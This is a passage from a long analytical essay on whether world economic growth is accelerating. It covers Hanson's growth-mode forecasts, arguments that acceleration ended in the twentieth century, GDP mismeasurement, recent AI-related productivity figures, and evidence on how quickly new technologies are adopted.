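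In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson tried to check his account against archaeology. Many researchers had proposed a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which does not fit his sequence of growth modes. He cited evidence that hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already contained objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit continuous acceleration as well as they fit his model. Hanson also assumed in the post that the change to farming was about as smooth as the change to industry, whereas in his preferred fit the change to farming is far more abrupt.

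### A doubling time of weeks

If growth has jumped before, it might jump again. To estimate when and by how much, Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones in how much the economy grows under one mode before another replaces it, and in how many times faster the new mode grows. Each past transition then gives a sample forecast.

| Method | Sample dates for the next mode | Date if brain growth is the guide | Doubling time of the next mode |
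|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |
| Preferred version, counting doublings of total output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Preferred version, counting each mode's own doublings while it is the largest | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

The most direct count in his preferred version gives transition dates of 1976 and 1996, and both had passed without a transition before he revised the paper in 2000. By then, the industrial mode had brought more doublings than hunting or farming did. The later dates of 2067 and 2075 come from starting the count in 2020 and assuming that industry doubles every 6.3 years from then on. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, and at that rate the same number of doublings would take until about 2170 or 2200.

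The figure of about two weeks depends on the same assumption. Hanson called it "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but it comes from only three ratios. One compares the growth of brains with the growth of economies, and another uses the 6.3-year doubling time, which has never occurred. If industry's doubling time is 20 years, the next mode's would be between one and five months. The plain sum, which fits almost as well and forecast the twentieth century better, allows a doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

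Hanson's forecast has varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short mailing-list announcement, forecast a doubling time of between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. The abstract of the later version says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

Even the slower forecasts imply extremely fast growth. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BCE and 2040. He suggested the cause might be computers that could replace most human labour, and cited observers who expected desktop computers to match the raw computing ability of a human brain in the mid-2020s. He also thought such growth would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

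Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defends the extrapolation in *A note on historical economic growth* as a reasonable best guess. He concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern, and adds that the practical conclusion resembles Roodman's, because both accounts allow for explosive growth this century. Roodman goes further, arguing that if each new mode is a hundred times faster than the last and brings a similar number of doublings, the modes get shorter, and an endless series of them would also take output to infinity by a finite date.

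A more modest forecast from the same history leaves the speed of the next mode open and asks only when the present one will end. Suppose that every doubling has the same unknown chance of being a mode's last. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, and industry has lasted about 10 so far, which makes 26.5 in all with two endings. Starting with no view about the size of that chance, the probability that the industrial mode survives n more doublings is:

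(26.5 / (26.5 + n))^2

That gives about a 14% chance that the current mode ends within the next two doublings, or roughly 40 years at the present pace. The median is 11 more doublings, or about 220 years. These estimates depend heavily on assuming a constant chance of ending. If modes become less likely to end the longer they last, a similar calculation can put the median beyond 170 doublings, more than any physical economy could sustain. Two completed cases are too few to show which assumption is right.

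### One step and perhaps no more

One can accept that industrialization was a jump without expecting another. Garfinkel argues that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. This weaker view does not require a law that produces growth modes, and it implies no expected date or speed for the next one.

The main argument that growth jumped a few times is that its sources changed. Garfinkel suggests that farming societies grew mostly by clearing land, spreading better crops and accumulating draught animals. They got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, fodder or fuel, and organized research played almost no part. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, mass education and laboratories. He also points out that growth rates differ enormously between modern countries for reasons that have little to do with population.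 Bad political institutions can hold a country back for decades, and growth can surge once they change. Every country before 1700 may have faced such obstacles.

Garfinkel summarizes a concrete version of the story from the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was unusually cheap. Expensive workers and cheap energy made it profitable to develop labour-saving machines, and those machines raised productivity and wages again, which encouraged more invention. The process then spread to other countries. This account does not imply that a second such process will start.

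Christiano objects that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump less likely. If seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, growth should change gradually. Garfinkel replies that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why, and that some caused others. Christiano also says that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly, even though that period has the best data. The poor fit is a real problem for Hanson's equations but less of one for the idea of a one-off transition, because growth could take any path from slow to fast as the transition spread unevenly around the world.

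The size of the change doesn't settle whether growth jumped. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots doubling times against world output and finds the Industrial Revolution almost perfectly on trend, though it calls the analysis very crude. Roodman himself writes in his comments on Garfinkel's essay that growth may well accelerate in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he says he has seen no simple theory that generates them.

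In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) treats industrialization as a single event that needed at least six unlikely steps, including a large enough population, better institutions and access to cheap energy. He dates its start to about 1700 and expects growth to end within 400 years as it hits physical limits, rather than give way to a faster mode. He estimates that world output has doubled about every 38 years since 1750, compared with about every 6,000 years for most of earlier history. The contrast is smaller for the period from year 1 to 1700, when the estimates in his own table imply a doubling time of about 940 years, close to Hanson's figure for farming. He also assumes the number of steps. In his model, that number should appear as an exponent in the growth of GDP before 1700, but the existing estimates gave 0.6, so he recalculated the GDP figures to produce a 6.

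## The case that acceleration ended in the twentieth century

Naudé expects growth to stop within a few centuries. A milder view is that growth will continue but has already stopped accelerating. Supporters of this view accept that the world economy accelerated for a very long time, and many also accept the feedback between people and ideas that Kremer described. They argue that this feedback ended when higher incomes no longer led families to have more children, and that growth has been fast but roughly steady since.

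### World growth since 1820

Most growth figures for the nineteenth century go back to the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose colleagues at the University of Groningen still update his estimates. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2024) takes World Bank figures for recent decades and extends them back in time using Maddison's growth rates. The table below gives Maddison's own averages up to 2001 and more recent data after that. The doubling times come from the unrounded rates.

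| Period | Population growth per year | Growth in output per person | Growth in total output | Doubling time of total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 74 years |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 23 years |
| 2000–2025 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 21 years |

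The doubling time of GDP fell from 74 years to 14, then rose above 20 as annual growth slowed from 4.9% to 3.4%. Slower population growth directly explains only about half of that slowdown, and slower growth in output per person explains the rest.

Unusual circumstances explain much of the peak. Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the Second World War and copying American techniques, which they could do only once. Without the years from 1950 to 1973, the growth rates since 1913 are 1.8%, 3.1% and 3.4%, which looks more like a slow rise than a halt. But the latest part of that rise came largely from China and India, which were also catching up.

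Income per person began to accelerate quite late. *The Maddison Project* (2024), GGDC's announcement of its latest data, reports that some places grew before 1820 but the world economy began to speed up only after that year. *GDP per capita since 1820* (Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden, 2014) reports that world output per person then rose tenfold by 2010, an average of 1.2% a year.

The world economy has not sustained growth of 4.7% a year, the rate that doubles output every 15 years, since the 1950s and 1960s. People still often cite that doubling time, which is the figure Hanson's plain sum gives for industry. The newest forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are well below 4.7%. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports figures from the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) of 3.5% growth in 2025, 3.1%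 in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, which correspond to doubling times of 20, 23 and 21 years. Over a century, output grows about 100-fold if it doubles every 15 years and about 20-fold if it doubles every 23.

The World Bank's forecast for 2026 is lower still, at 2.6%, a rate at which output would double in 27 years (Wealth Professional, *World Bank warns 2020s may be weakest decade for global growth*). The World Bank converts each country's output at market exchange rates, while the IMF's main figure adjusts for differences in prices, which gives more weight to poorer countries that are growing quickly. The World Bank (2025) had already forecast that average growth in the first seven years of the 2020s would be slower than in any decade since the 1960s.

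### Steady growth at the frontier

World averages mix countries that invent new techniques with countries that copy them. To see whether invention is speeding up, economists look at frontier economies, usually the United States. Davidson plots American output per person since 1870 on a logarithmic chart, where it follows a nearly straight line, meaning that growth has held fairly steady at about 2% a year. He adds that recent data, if anything, suggest a slowdown.

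freerangestats.info's *Long term economic growth rates* (2026) draws similar charts for several countries between 1900 and 2023, each with a straight line for comparison. Denmark grew fairly steadily apart from wartime destruction. Britain struggled after the First World War, then grew faster until the early 2000s, and Japan has stagnated in recent decades. The straight lines join the first and last observations, so they touch the data at both ends whatever happened in between.

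French output per person grew by about 1.8% a year on average between 1870 and 2010, but the rate was 4% between 1950 and 1973 and only about 1.4% afterwards. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, put output per person at $1,876 in 1870, $3,485 in 1913, $5,186 in 1950 and $12,824 in 1973, in 1990 dollars. It was a little over $21,000 in 2010. In 1950 France was well behind the United States and could grow by catching up.

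Davidson notes that the growth rate of output per person in the leading countries has risen over the past 300 years, but not since about 1900. So the acceleration ended in those countries some sixty years before it ended in the world as a whole, where poorer countries were still starting to industrialize.

### The broken link between output and people

The demographic transition broke the first step of Kremer's feedback loop, in which higher output leads to a larger population. An economy could now become much richer without adding potential inventors.

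Slate Star Codex argues that this is why world growth stopped accelerating around 1960. Industrial societies put much of their extra output into machinery such as tractors, which can do the work of many farmhands but can't invent better tractors. Rich countries could still send more people to university, but that raises the number of researchers far less reliably than population growth once did.

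The essay applies the same idea to Britain. Before about 1650, repeated plagues kept the population down even when there was enough food for more people. After about 1850, births no longer kept up with output. British output roughly followed a hyperbola only between those dates, when growth in output still led to growth in population. The essay acknowledges that this fit depends on judging graphs by eye and ignoring many outliers.

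The timing is a problem for the world version of the argument. Population growth peaked in 1968, and people born after that did not begin research careers until the 1990s, but growth in output per person halved straight after 1973. A shortage of new inventors cannot have caused such an early drop. The end of post-war catch-up is a better explanation.

Davidson's version avoids this problem because he dates the break to about 1880, when birth rates were falling in the leading countries. In his account, after this transition higher output could no longer increase labour, only capital and technology, which was not enough to keep growth accelerating. Growth there became steady instead of fading away because the number of researchers kept rising for other reasons, such as longer education and larger research budgets, and this roughly offset the growing difficulty of research.

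The balance follows from the equation for harder ideas in Kremer's model, with the number of researchers R in place of the whole population:

g = c · R / A^θ

Here g is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, and θ measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. If g is to stay constant, R must grow exactly as fast as A^θ. The growth rate of R is then θ times g, so:

g = (growth rate of R) / θ

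A constant number of researchers would therefore produce slower and slower growth. For growth to stay steady, the number of researchers must keep rising by a constant percentage.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues measured research productivity by dividing productivity growth by the effective number of researchers, which they estimated as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Since the 1930s, the effective number of researchers in the United States has risen 23-fold, or by 4.3% a year, but productivity growth has not risen with it. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

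Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. People often cite this pattern, known as Moore's law, as evidence of accelerating technology. Maintaining that constant pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, and research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found declining research productivity in crop yields and medicine.

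Chips are in one sense the most favourable case, because each of the roughly 21 doublings over the period needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before. For the American economy as a whole, productivity grew by very roughly 1.4% a year while research grew by 4.3%, which makes θ about 3. Each doubling of technology would then need eight times as many researchers to keep progress at the same pace.

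With θ at 3, losing labour from the feedback can turn accelerating growth into slowing growth. Suppose that doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, a common assumption, and that doubling all past research improves technology by 26%, as θ implies. If the workforce doubles as well, output rises about 2.5-fold, which is more than the inputs rose, so growth accelerates. If the workforce stays the same, output rises only 1.6-fold, and growth slows unless something else adds researchers. Roodman drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same American data, probably because output in his model can also increase people's skills.

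One objection to the evidence on chips is that progress may slow within each product while new products take over. The figures for the whole economy largely avoid this problem because they include new products. Another objection is that percentages make research look worse than it is. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts, so equal gains become smaller percentages of a larger total. He may be right, and research productivity may have fallen less than the 41-fold drop suggests. But growth by constant amounts would still mean a falling growth rate, which doesn't support the claim that growth is accelerating.

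The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever. If growth in the number of researchers fell from 4.3% to 1% a year, technology growth in this model would eventually fall from 1.4% to about 0.3%, and technology's doubling time would lengthen from roughly 50 years to 210. Davidson therefore considers stagnation highly plausible as population growth slows over this century.

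### Gordon's special century

The economist Robert Gordon reaches a similar conclusion from the history of American living standards. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 changed daily life more than any other period, and that its main achievements, such as replacing oil lamps with electric light and building cities' first sewer systems, can happen only once.

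Gordon cites, for example, an estimate that a North Carolina housewife in the 1880s walked nearly 150 miles a year to carry about 35 tons of water. Running water ended that work, and no later improvement in plumbing could save nearly as much effort.

Comparing American households at three dates is a rough test of his claim. The 1940 figures for homes come mostly from that year's census.

| | 1870 | 1940 | Today |
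|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Candles and oil lamps | Electric light in 79% of homes | Electric light in nearly all homes |
| Water | Carried by hand in most homes | Running water in 70% of homes | Running water in nearly all homes |
| Cold storage | Ice, where available | Mechanical refrigerators in 44% of homes | Refrigerators in nearly all homes |
| Communication | Letters and the telegraph | Radio in 83% of homes, telephones in about 37% | Mobile phones and the internet |
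| Fast travel | Steam trains | Cars and propeller aircraft | Cars and jets |
| Deaths before age one, per 1,000 births | About 175 | 47 | Fewer than 6 |
| Life expectancy at birth | About 45 years | 63 years | 79 years |

Changes in the home support Gordon's view. A person from 1940 would recognize most of a modern kitchen, but a person from 1870 would not have recognized a well-equipped kitchen from 1940. Travel also supports his view, since airliners are no faster today than in the 1960s. But many families still lacked the new technologies in 1940, and almost half of homes did not have complete plumbing. For these families, much of the change came in the next thirty years, which still fall within Gordon's century.

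Communication is the clearest exception. Someone from 1940 knew telephones and radio, but nothing like a pocket device that can search much of the world's published information. The comparison also favours Gordon because it focuses on houses, which computers have changed less than offices and laboratories.

Infant mortality fell by about 128 deaths per 1,000 births between 1870 and 1940 and by about 41 afterwards. In percentage terms, however, it fell faster after 1940, at about 2.5% a year compared with 1.9% before. Gordon is right that the earlier fall was larger, but that doesn't settle whether the rate of improvement slowed.

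His productivity figures are more direct evidence. American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 1.6% between 1970 and 2014. Growth in output per person slowed less, from 2.4% to 1.8%, because working hours per person fell in the first period and rose slightly in the second, when many more women took paid jobs. The fairly straight line for American income therefore understates the slowdown in productivity growth.

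### What GDP misses

The main objection to this argument is that the statistics miss progress. If a new product is much better than the old one but costs the same, GDP does not reflect the improvement unless statisticians adjust the price for quality. GDP also leaves out most of the value of free products.

The economist William Nordhaus showed how large the error can be by tracing the price of light. Official price indexes followed the prices of candles, fuel, electricity or bulbs rather than the price of the light people wanted from them. Nordhaus compared the cost of a fixed amount of light over time, and measured the output of a wood fire and an antique Roman oil lamp. Buying 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light an ordinary bulb gives in an hour, took a worker more than five hours of labor in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992. Conventional indexes had overstated the growth in the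 price of light by about 3.6% a year.

Light is an extreme case, and most goods have not improved nearly as much. Nor does it show that recent growth in particular is understated, because much of the improvement came before 1950. Statisticians also missed many of the improvements in living standards during Gordon's special century. An early course of antibiotics could save a life for a few dollars, but GDP counted only what the drug sold for. Carrying water at home was unpaid, so ending that work did not directly add to GDP.

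Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if it has become worse. If true frontier growth had risen from 2% in 1900 to 4% today while measured growth stayed at 2%, statisticians would have missed no growth in 1900 and would be missing half of it now. Nordhaus's evidence makes it very unlikely that they missed none in 1900.

Free digital services are the best candidate for a measurement problem that has become worse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answers in 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. These choices were hypothetical, but in separate experiments about Facebook, some participants had to give it up to receive the money. In later work with other colleagues, Brynjolfsson estimated that counting Facebook's benefits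 would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth.

The economist Chad Syverson asked in 2017 whether such benefits could explain the slowdown in American productivity after 2004. Growth in output per hour had fallen from 2.8% a year to 1.3%. Without that fall, output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher, or more than $9,000 per person. Even the largest estimate he found for the benefits of internet technologies was less than a third of that amount.

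Syverson ran three other tests. Productivity had slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology. To fill even a modest share of the gap, the digital industries would have had to grow several times as fast as the official figures showed. He also examined whether companies were paying workers to make free products, which would push measured national income above measured output. Income did exceed output, but it had started to do so before the slowdown, and the excess came from high profits rather than wages.

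The survey values for search engines may not reverse his result, even though $17,530 multiplied by about 250 million American adults is more than $4 trillion, which exceeds the missing output. Search engines and email were already common in 2004, so only part of that value can have arrived during the slowdown. The survey also measures what people would demand to give something up, while GDP measures what they pay for it. If the calculation includes benefits beyond what people pay for the internet, it must include them for earlier inventions too. A family in 1940 might well have demanded an enormous sum to give up running water.

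Mismeasurement therefore makes past and present growth rates uncertain, but it gives much less support to the claim that frontier growth has been accelerating all along.

### AI in the figures for 2025 and 2026

Spending on artificial intelligence can raise GDP in two ways. Building a data centre counts as output immediately, even if the computers later turn out to be useless. The spending can also raise GDP if workers and companies produce more by using AI, and a lasting acceleration would need this second effect.

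Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the IMF expects strong AI investment to offset the damage from the war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel. Without the investment, growth would presumably be below 3.1%. The benefits are concentrated in a few places. Fortune reports that 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April.

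*IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that the IMF treats AI investment as a boost to demand and says it remains to be seen whether productivity growth will turn it into a boost to supply. A change in expectations about AI's profits could also cut the investment sharply.

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). But a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The preliminary estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and output per hour was only 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

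Longer periods are more informative. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Its doubling time has dropped from 47 years to about 30, which is close to the post-war average. Growth since the start of 2023 looks more like a break from that average. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, puts it at 2.7% a year through the third quarter of 2025. This faster growth began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is probably too soon for AI to have caused much of it.

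The recovery counts against Gordon's forecast of 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040, although his measure covers the whole economy and usually grows more slowly than the official series for businesses. The recovery is not yet evidence of growth beyond the historical range. Manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since late 2019, and the IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

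Fortune (2026) reports a World Bank estimate that AI would lift productivity growth in the next decade above its weak 2020s average, even if the technology disappoints. In a well-managed scenario, world growth in the 2030s would exceed the average of the 2000s, the most prosperous decade since the 1970s.

### Fast growth without acceleration

Growth that has stopped accelerating can still be very fast by historical standards. Figures in DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* imply that world output doubled about every 190 years between 1500 and 1800. Even at the modest growth rate the IMF forecasts for 2026, it would double every 23 years. Steady growth of 2% a year in income per person would make people about seven times richer in a century.

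Many economists expect roughly that rate to continue. In a survey that Davidson cites, experts predicted on average that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the organizers gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century, and didn't show them the longer record of acceleration or suggest what might restart it.

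Davidson himself thinks 120 years of steady frontier growth is too short a period to rule out another rise in the growth rate. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and then a few hundred to reach 3%. The data wouldn't show a sixty-year pause in acceleration in the distant past, because estimates for early history are centuries apart.

His explanation for the halt also implies a way for acceleration to resume. If AI systems could do research as well as people, companies could use extra output to build computers that run more AI researchers. Their ideas would raise output, which would pay for still more AI researchers, restoring the link that falling birth rates had broken. Slate Star Codex makes the same exception. Both accounts explain why growth stopped accelerating when only people could do research, so neither implies that it must stay steady once machines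 can do it too.

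## The case that new technologies are adopted faster

Income per person in the leading economies has grown at about the same rate for over a century, but new products could still be reaching people sooner than they used to. Many people who say change is speeding up mean this. Their best-known evidence is a short table of how many years each invention took to reach a quarter of Americans.

### The Dallas table

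The table comes from Cox and Alm (1996), in *The Economy at Light Speed*, an essay in the annual report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks that make up the American central bank. Michael Cox was the bank's economic adviser. He and Richard Alm thought that weak growth figures were making Americans too pessimistic, because the figures missed much of what new technology did for them. They listed eleven products under the title "The Newer, the Faster". People usually quote these six:

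| Product | Start date | What happened then | Threshold | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | Bell's patent | A quarter of households | 35 |
| Radio | 1906 | An early broadcast of voice and music | A quarter of households | 22 |
| Television | 1926 | Baird's working television | A quarter of households | 26 |
| Personal computer | 1975 | The first kits for hobbyists | A quarter of households | 16 |
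| Mobile phone | 1983 | The first commercial network in the US | One phone for every four registered cars | 13 |
| Internet | 1991 | The opening of the Web to the public | A quarter of households | 7 |

Cox and Alm call every start date the year of invention, but the events that best match their dates, shown in the table, mark different stages of development. The telephone is dated from 1876, when Bell's device was barely usable, while the mobile phone is dated from when customers could sign up for a service, ten years after the first call from a handheld phone.

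The other five products are electricity (46 years), the car (55), the aeroplane (64), the video recorder (34) and the microwave oven (30). Products from before 1904 took 35 to 64 years, those from 1906 to 1953 took 22 to 34, and those from 1975 onwards took 7 to 16. The times fell clearly from one era to the next, but not steadily, since the microwave oven took longer than the radio. The aeroplane's figure means very little because it counts the years until Americans flew a quarter as many miles per person as they did in 1996, so it depends on how much they flew in 1996.

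The mobile phone's adoption time of 13 years is odd too. Americans had about 44 million mobile subscriptions at the end of 1996, or roughly one for every six people. They didn't reach one for every four until around the end of 1998, which would make the adoption time 15 years.

The seven-year figure for the internet was a forecast. It covers 1991 to 1998, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published the essay on March 19, 1997. The forecast was good, because a Census Bureau survey in December 1998 found that 26% of households were online.

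### How Kurzweil used it

Kurzweil plotted adoption times on a logarithmic chart called "Mass Use of Inventions". When presenting it, Kurzweil (2006) said that the Web had taken only seven years and that the trend was better than exponential. (He also said the telephone had taken half a century to reach a quarter of the population, 15 years longer than in the Dallas table.) In 2014 *The Economist* drew its own chart from the data on his book's website, and DeSilver republished that chart for Pew.

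For the telephone, television, computer, mobile phone and internet, the figures in *The Economist*'s chart are identical to Cox and Alm's, which makes the Dallas table the likely source. Both versions have radio reaching a quarter of homes in 1928, but the chart starts radio in 1897 instead of 1906, so it takes 31 years instead of 22. The earlier start makes the pattern look much neater. In the Dallas table, radio spread faster than television, which came twenty years later, whereas in the chart each technology spread faster than the one before, taking 35, 31, 26, 16, 13 and 7 years.

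The adoption chart matters a great deal to Kurzweil's forecasts. He is also known for a chart of historical milestones, but in a reply to a critic in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he wrote that extending that chart into the future was not valid and pointed to the chart of adoption times instead. He expects the pace of change to keep rising until human and machine intelligence merge around 2045.

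Kurzweil says adoption times now halve every decade. The most recent products in the Dallas table come close to this rate, with adoption times falling from 16 years for the computer to 7 for the internet, a halving about every 13 years. From the telephone to the internet, however, adoption times halved only about every 50 years. If they had halved every decade since 1876, a product launched in 1991 would have reached a quarter of Americans in four days. Kurzweil could reply that the halving time has itself shortened, but then his figure for the present depends on three products, one of which had not yet reached a quarter of Americans when Cox and Alm published.

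### From a tenth of households to half

The Dallas table combines the time before a product went on general sale with the time it then took to spread. The household figures behind Our World in Data's chart and similar charts in newspapers can be used to measure the spread alone.

The early figures are less certain. According to the notes to one such chart, *Penetration Rates of Consumer Technologies*, staff estimated the number of households before 1900 and the number of homes with electricity in most years between 1908 and 1920.

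| Product | About 10% of households | About 50% of households | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1914 | 1946 | 32 |
| Radio | 1926 | 1931 | 5 |
| Television | 1950 | 1954 | 4 |
| Colour television | 1966 | 1972 | 6 |
| Computer | 1985 | 1996 | 11 |
| Mobile phone | 1994 | 2000 | 6 |
| Internet | 1994 | 2001 | 7 |

All the dates except those for the first televisions come from *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a blog post whose author read them off a chart. About 9% of homes had a television in 1950 and 56% by 1954, according to McGraw-Hill Education's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013).

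Dates read off a chart can be off by several years. The Dallas table implies that telephones had already reached 25% of homes in 1911. If so, they must have reached 10% before 1911, not in 1914, and their climb to 50% probably took closer to 40 years. In the Census Bureau's surveys, computers didn't pass 50% until 2000, so their climb took about 15 years.

The telephone spread much more slowly than anything else in the table, partly because many families gave up their phones in the Depression. The share of homes with one fell from about 41% in 1930 to 37% in 1940. After the telephone, there is no sign of a speed-up. Radio in the 1920s and television in the 1950s both went from a tenth of homes to half at least as fast as the mobile phone and the internet did. McGraw-Hill Education reports that radio sales rose from $10 million in 1922 to more than $358 million in 1924.

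A higher threshold gives a similar result. According to census figures in Caslon Analytics' *Communication Statistics*, the telephone took 63 years to reach 70% of households, the mobile phone 20 and AM radio only 15.

The tablet computer is a better example for the case that adoption has sped up. It went from almost no households to half of them in about five years, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief history of technology*. Television took about eight years to reach half of households, starting from 0.05% in 1946.

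Most of the fall in adoption times in the Dallas table happens before a tenth of households own the product. Television took 24 years after Baird's demonstration to reach 9% of homes, while the internet took about three years after the Web opened to reach 10%. A shorter wait between invention and mass sale would still be a real speed-up, but the length of that wait depends heavily on the chosen start date.

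### How long inventions take to reach a country

The best scholarly evidence for faster adoption comes from comparing countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured how long after its invention a technology came into use in each country, which they call the adoption lag. They covered 166 countries over two centuries and 15 technologies, including some for transport, telecommunications, steelmaking and health care.

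Most countries have no record of when a technology first arrived. The surviving records are mostly totals, such as the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel produced in a year, and they often begin long after the first use. A low total could mean that the country started late or that it uses little of the technology. Comin and Hobijn therefore inferred the starting date from the shape of the curve of these totals over time.

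In their model, a technology is a series of versions, like successive models of tractor, each more productive than the one before. When a country has only just adopted the technology, it has few versions to choose from, so each additional one helps a lot. As the choice widens, an extra version adds less, and eventually only the steady improvement in quality is left. The productivity of the technology therefore grows at this rate:

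growth rate = γ / (1 − e^(−k · s))

Here, s is the number of years since the technology arrived in the country, γ is the constant rate at which new versions improve, and k determines how quickly the extra benefit of variety fades. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts steep and bends towards a straight line with slope γ. If the curve is still bending sharply, it means the country adopted the technology recently.

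Suppose γ is 2% and k is 0.07. Growth is then 6.8% five years after the technology arrives, 2.7% after 20 years and 2.1% after 50. If the invention is 60 years old, a country where growth is still 6.8% must have adopted it five years ago, so its lag is 55 years. A country where growth is 2.7% has a lag of 40 years. Heavier use raises the whole curve without changing how much it bends, which is how the method separates late adoption from light use. (The full calculation also allows for the growth of the economy as a whole, which raises demand for most things.)

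The average adoption lag was 45 years. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gave an average of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries, so the speed-up began long before computers or post-war globalization, which people often give as its causes.

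The Living Library's *Technology and Economic Prosperity*, which summarizes later work by Comin and Martí Mestieri, reports that the mechanical spindle took 119 years on average to spread from Europe to poorer parts of the world, while the internet took seven. This means the time halved about every 50 years over roughly two centuries, the same pace as between the telephone and the internet in the Dallas table. But both calculations compare one very old product with one very fast one, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

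Such comparisons can make adoption lags look too short for recent inventions. In data that end around 2000, a technology invented in 1980 can't have a lag of more than about 20 years, and any country that adopts it later is missing from the average. This bias can't explain the result for the internet, which had reached nearly every country by then, but it could exaggerate the trend for technologies that were still spreading. The estimates also depend on the assumed shape of the adoption curve. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 technology-country pairs, but their method gave precise and plausible lags for only two thirds of them.

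A later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, applied the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding newer inventions in computing, communications and sustainable energy. The average lag fell to 41 years. This is consistent with newer technologies arriving sooner, although the set of countries also changed.

The Dallas table measures how long a technology takes to reach a quarter of households, but a country's adoption lag can end decades earlier, when the first few businesses start using the technology. The lags are good evidence that inventions cross borders sooner than they used to, but they don't show that a product spreads faster within a country once it has arrived.

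### Earlier arrival, lighter use

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, explain why many poor countries have not caught up with rich ones even though new technologies now reach them so quickly. They found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries had converged over the past two centuries, but that the intensity of use had diverged, with poor countries using each technology less and less relative to rich ones.

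*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, by Comin and Mestieri, covers 25 technologies and 139 countries. It finds that the adoption curves for one technology have roughly the same shape in different countries. The curve is shifted to the right in countries that adopt the technology later, and down in countries that use less of it. Barriers to adoption, such as policies that make it costly for firms to invest, can keep a curve low long after the technology has arrived.

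Incomes diverged in the nineteenth century partly because some countries waited generations for machines that others already used. In the twentieth century, they diverged because developing economies used new technologies less intensively than advanced ones. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* puts the average intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. Less intensive use is also one reason why inventions can arrive sooner without speeding up economic growth.

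### Why adoption might speed up

Some of the proposed causes would make almost every product spread faster. One is rising income, which lets more people afford a new product soon after its launch. Cox and Alm add that lower trade barriers and cheaper transport give sellers a larger market, which makes launching products quickly more profitable. They also argue that news of a new product now travels faster.

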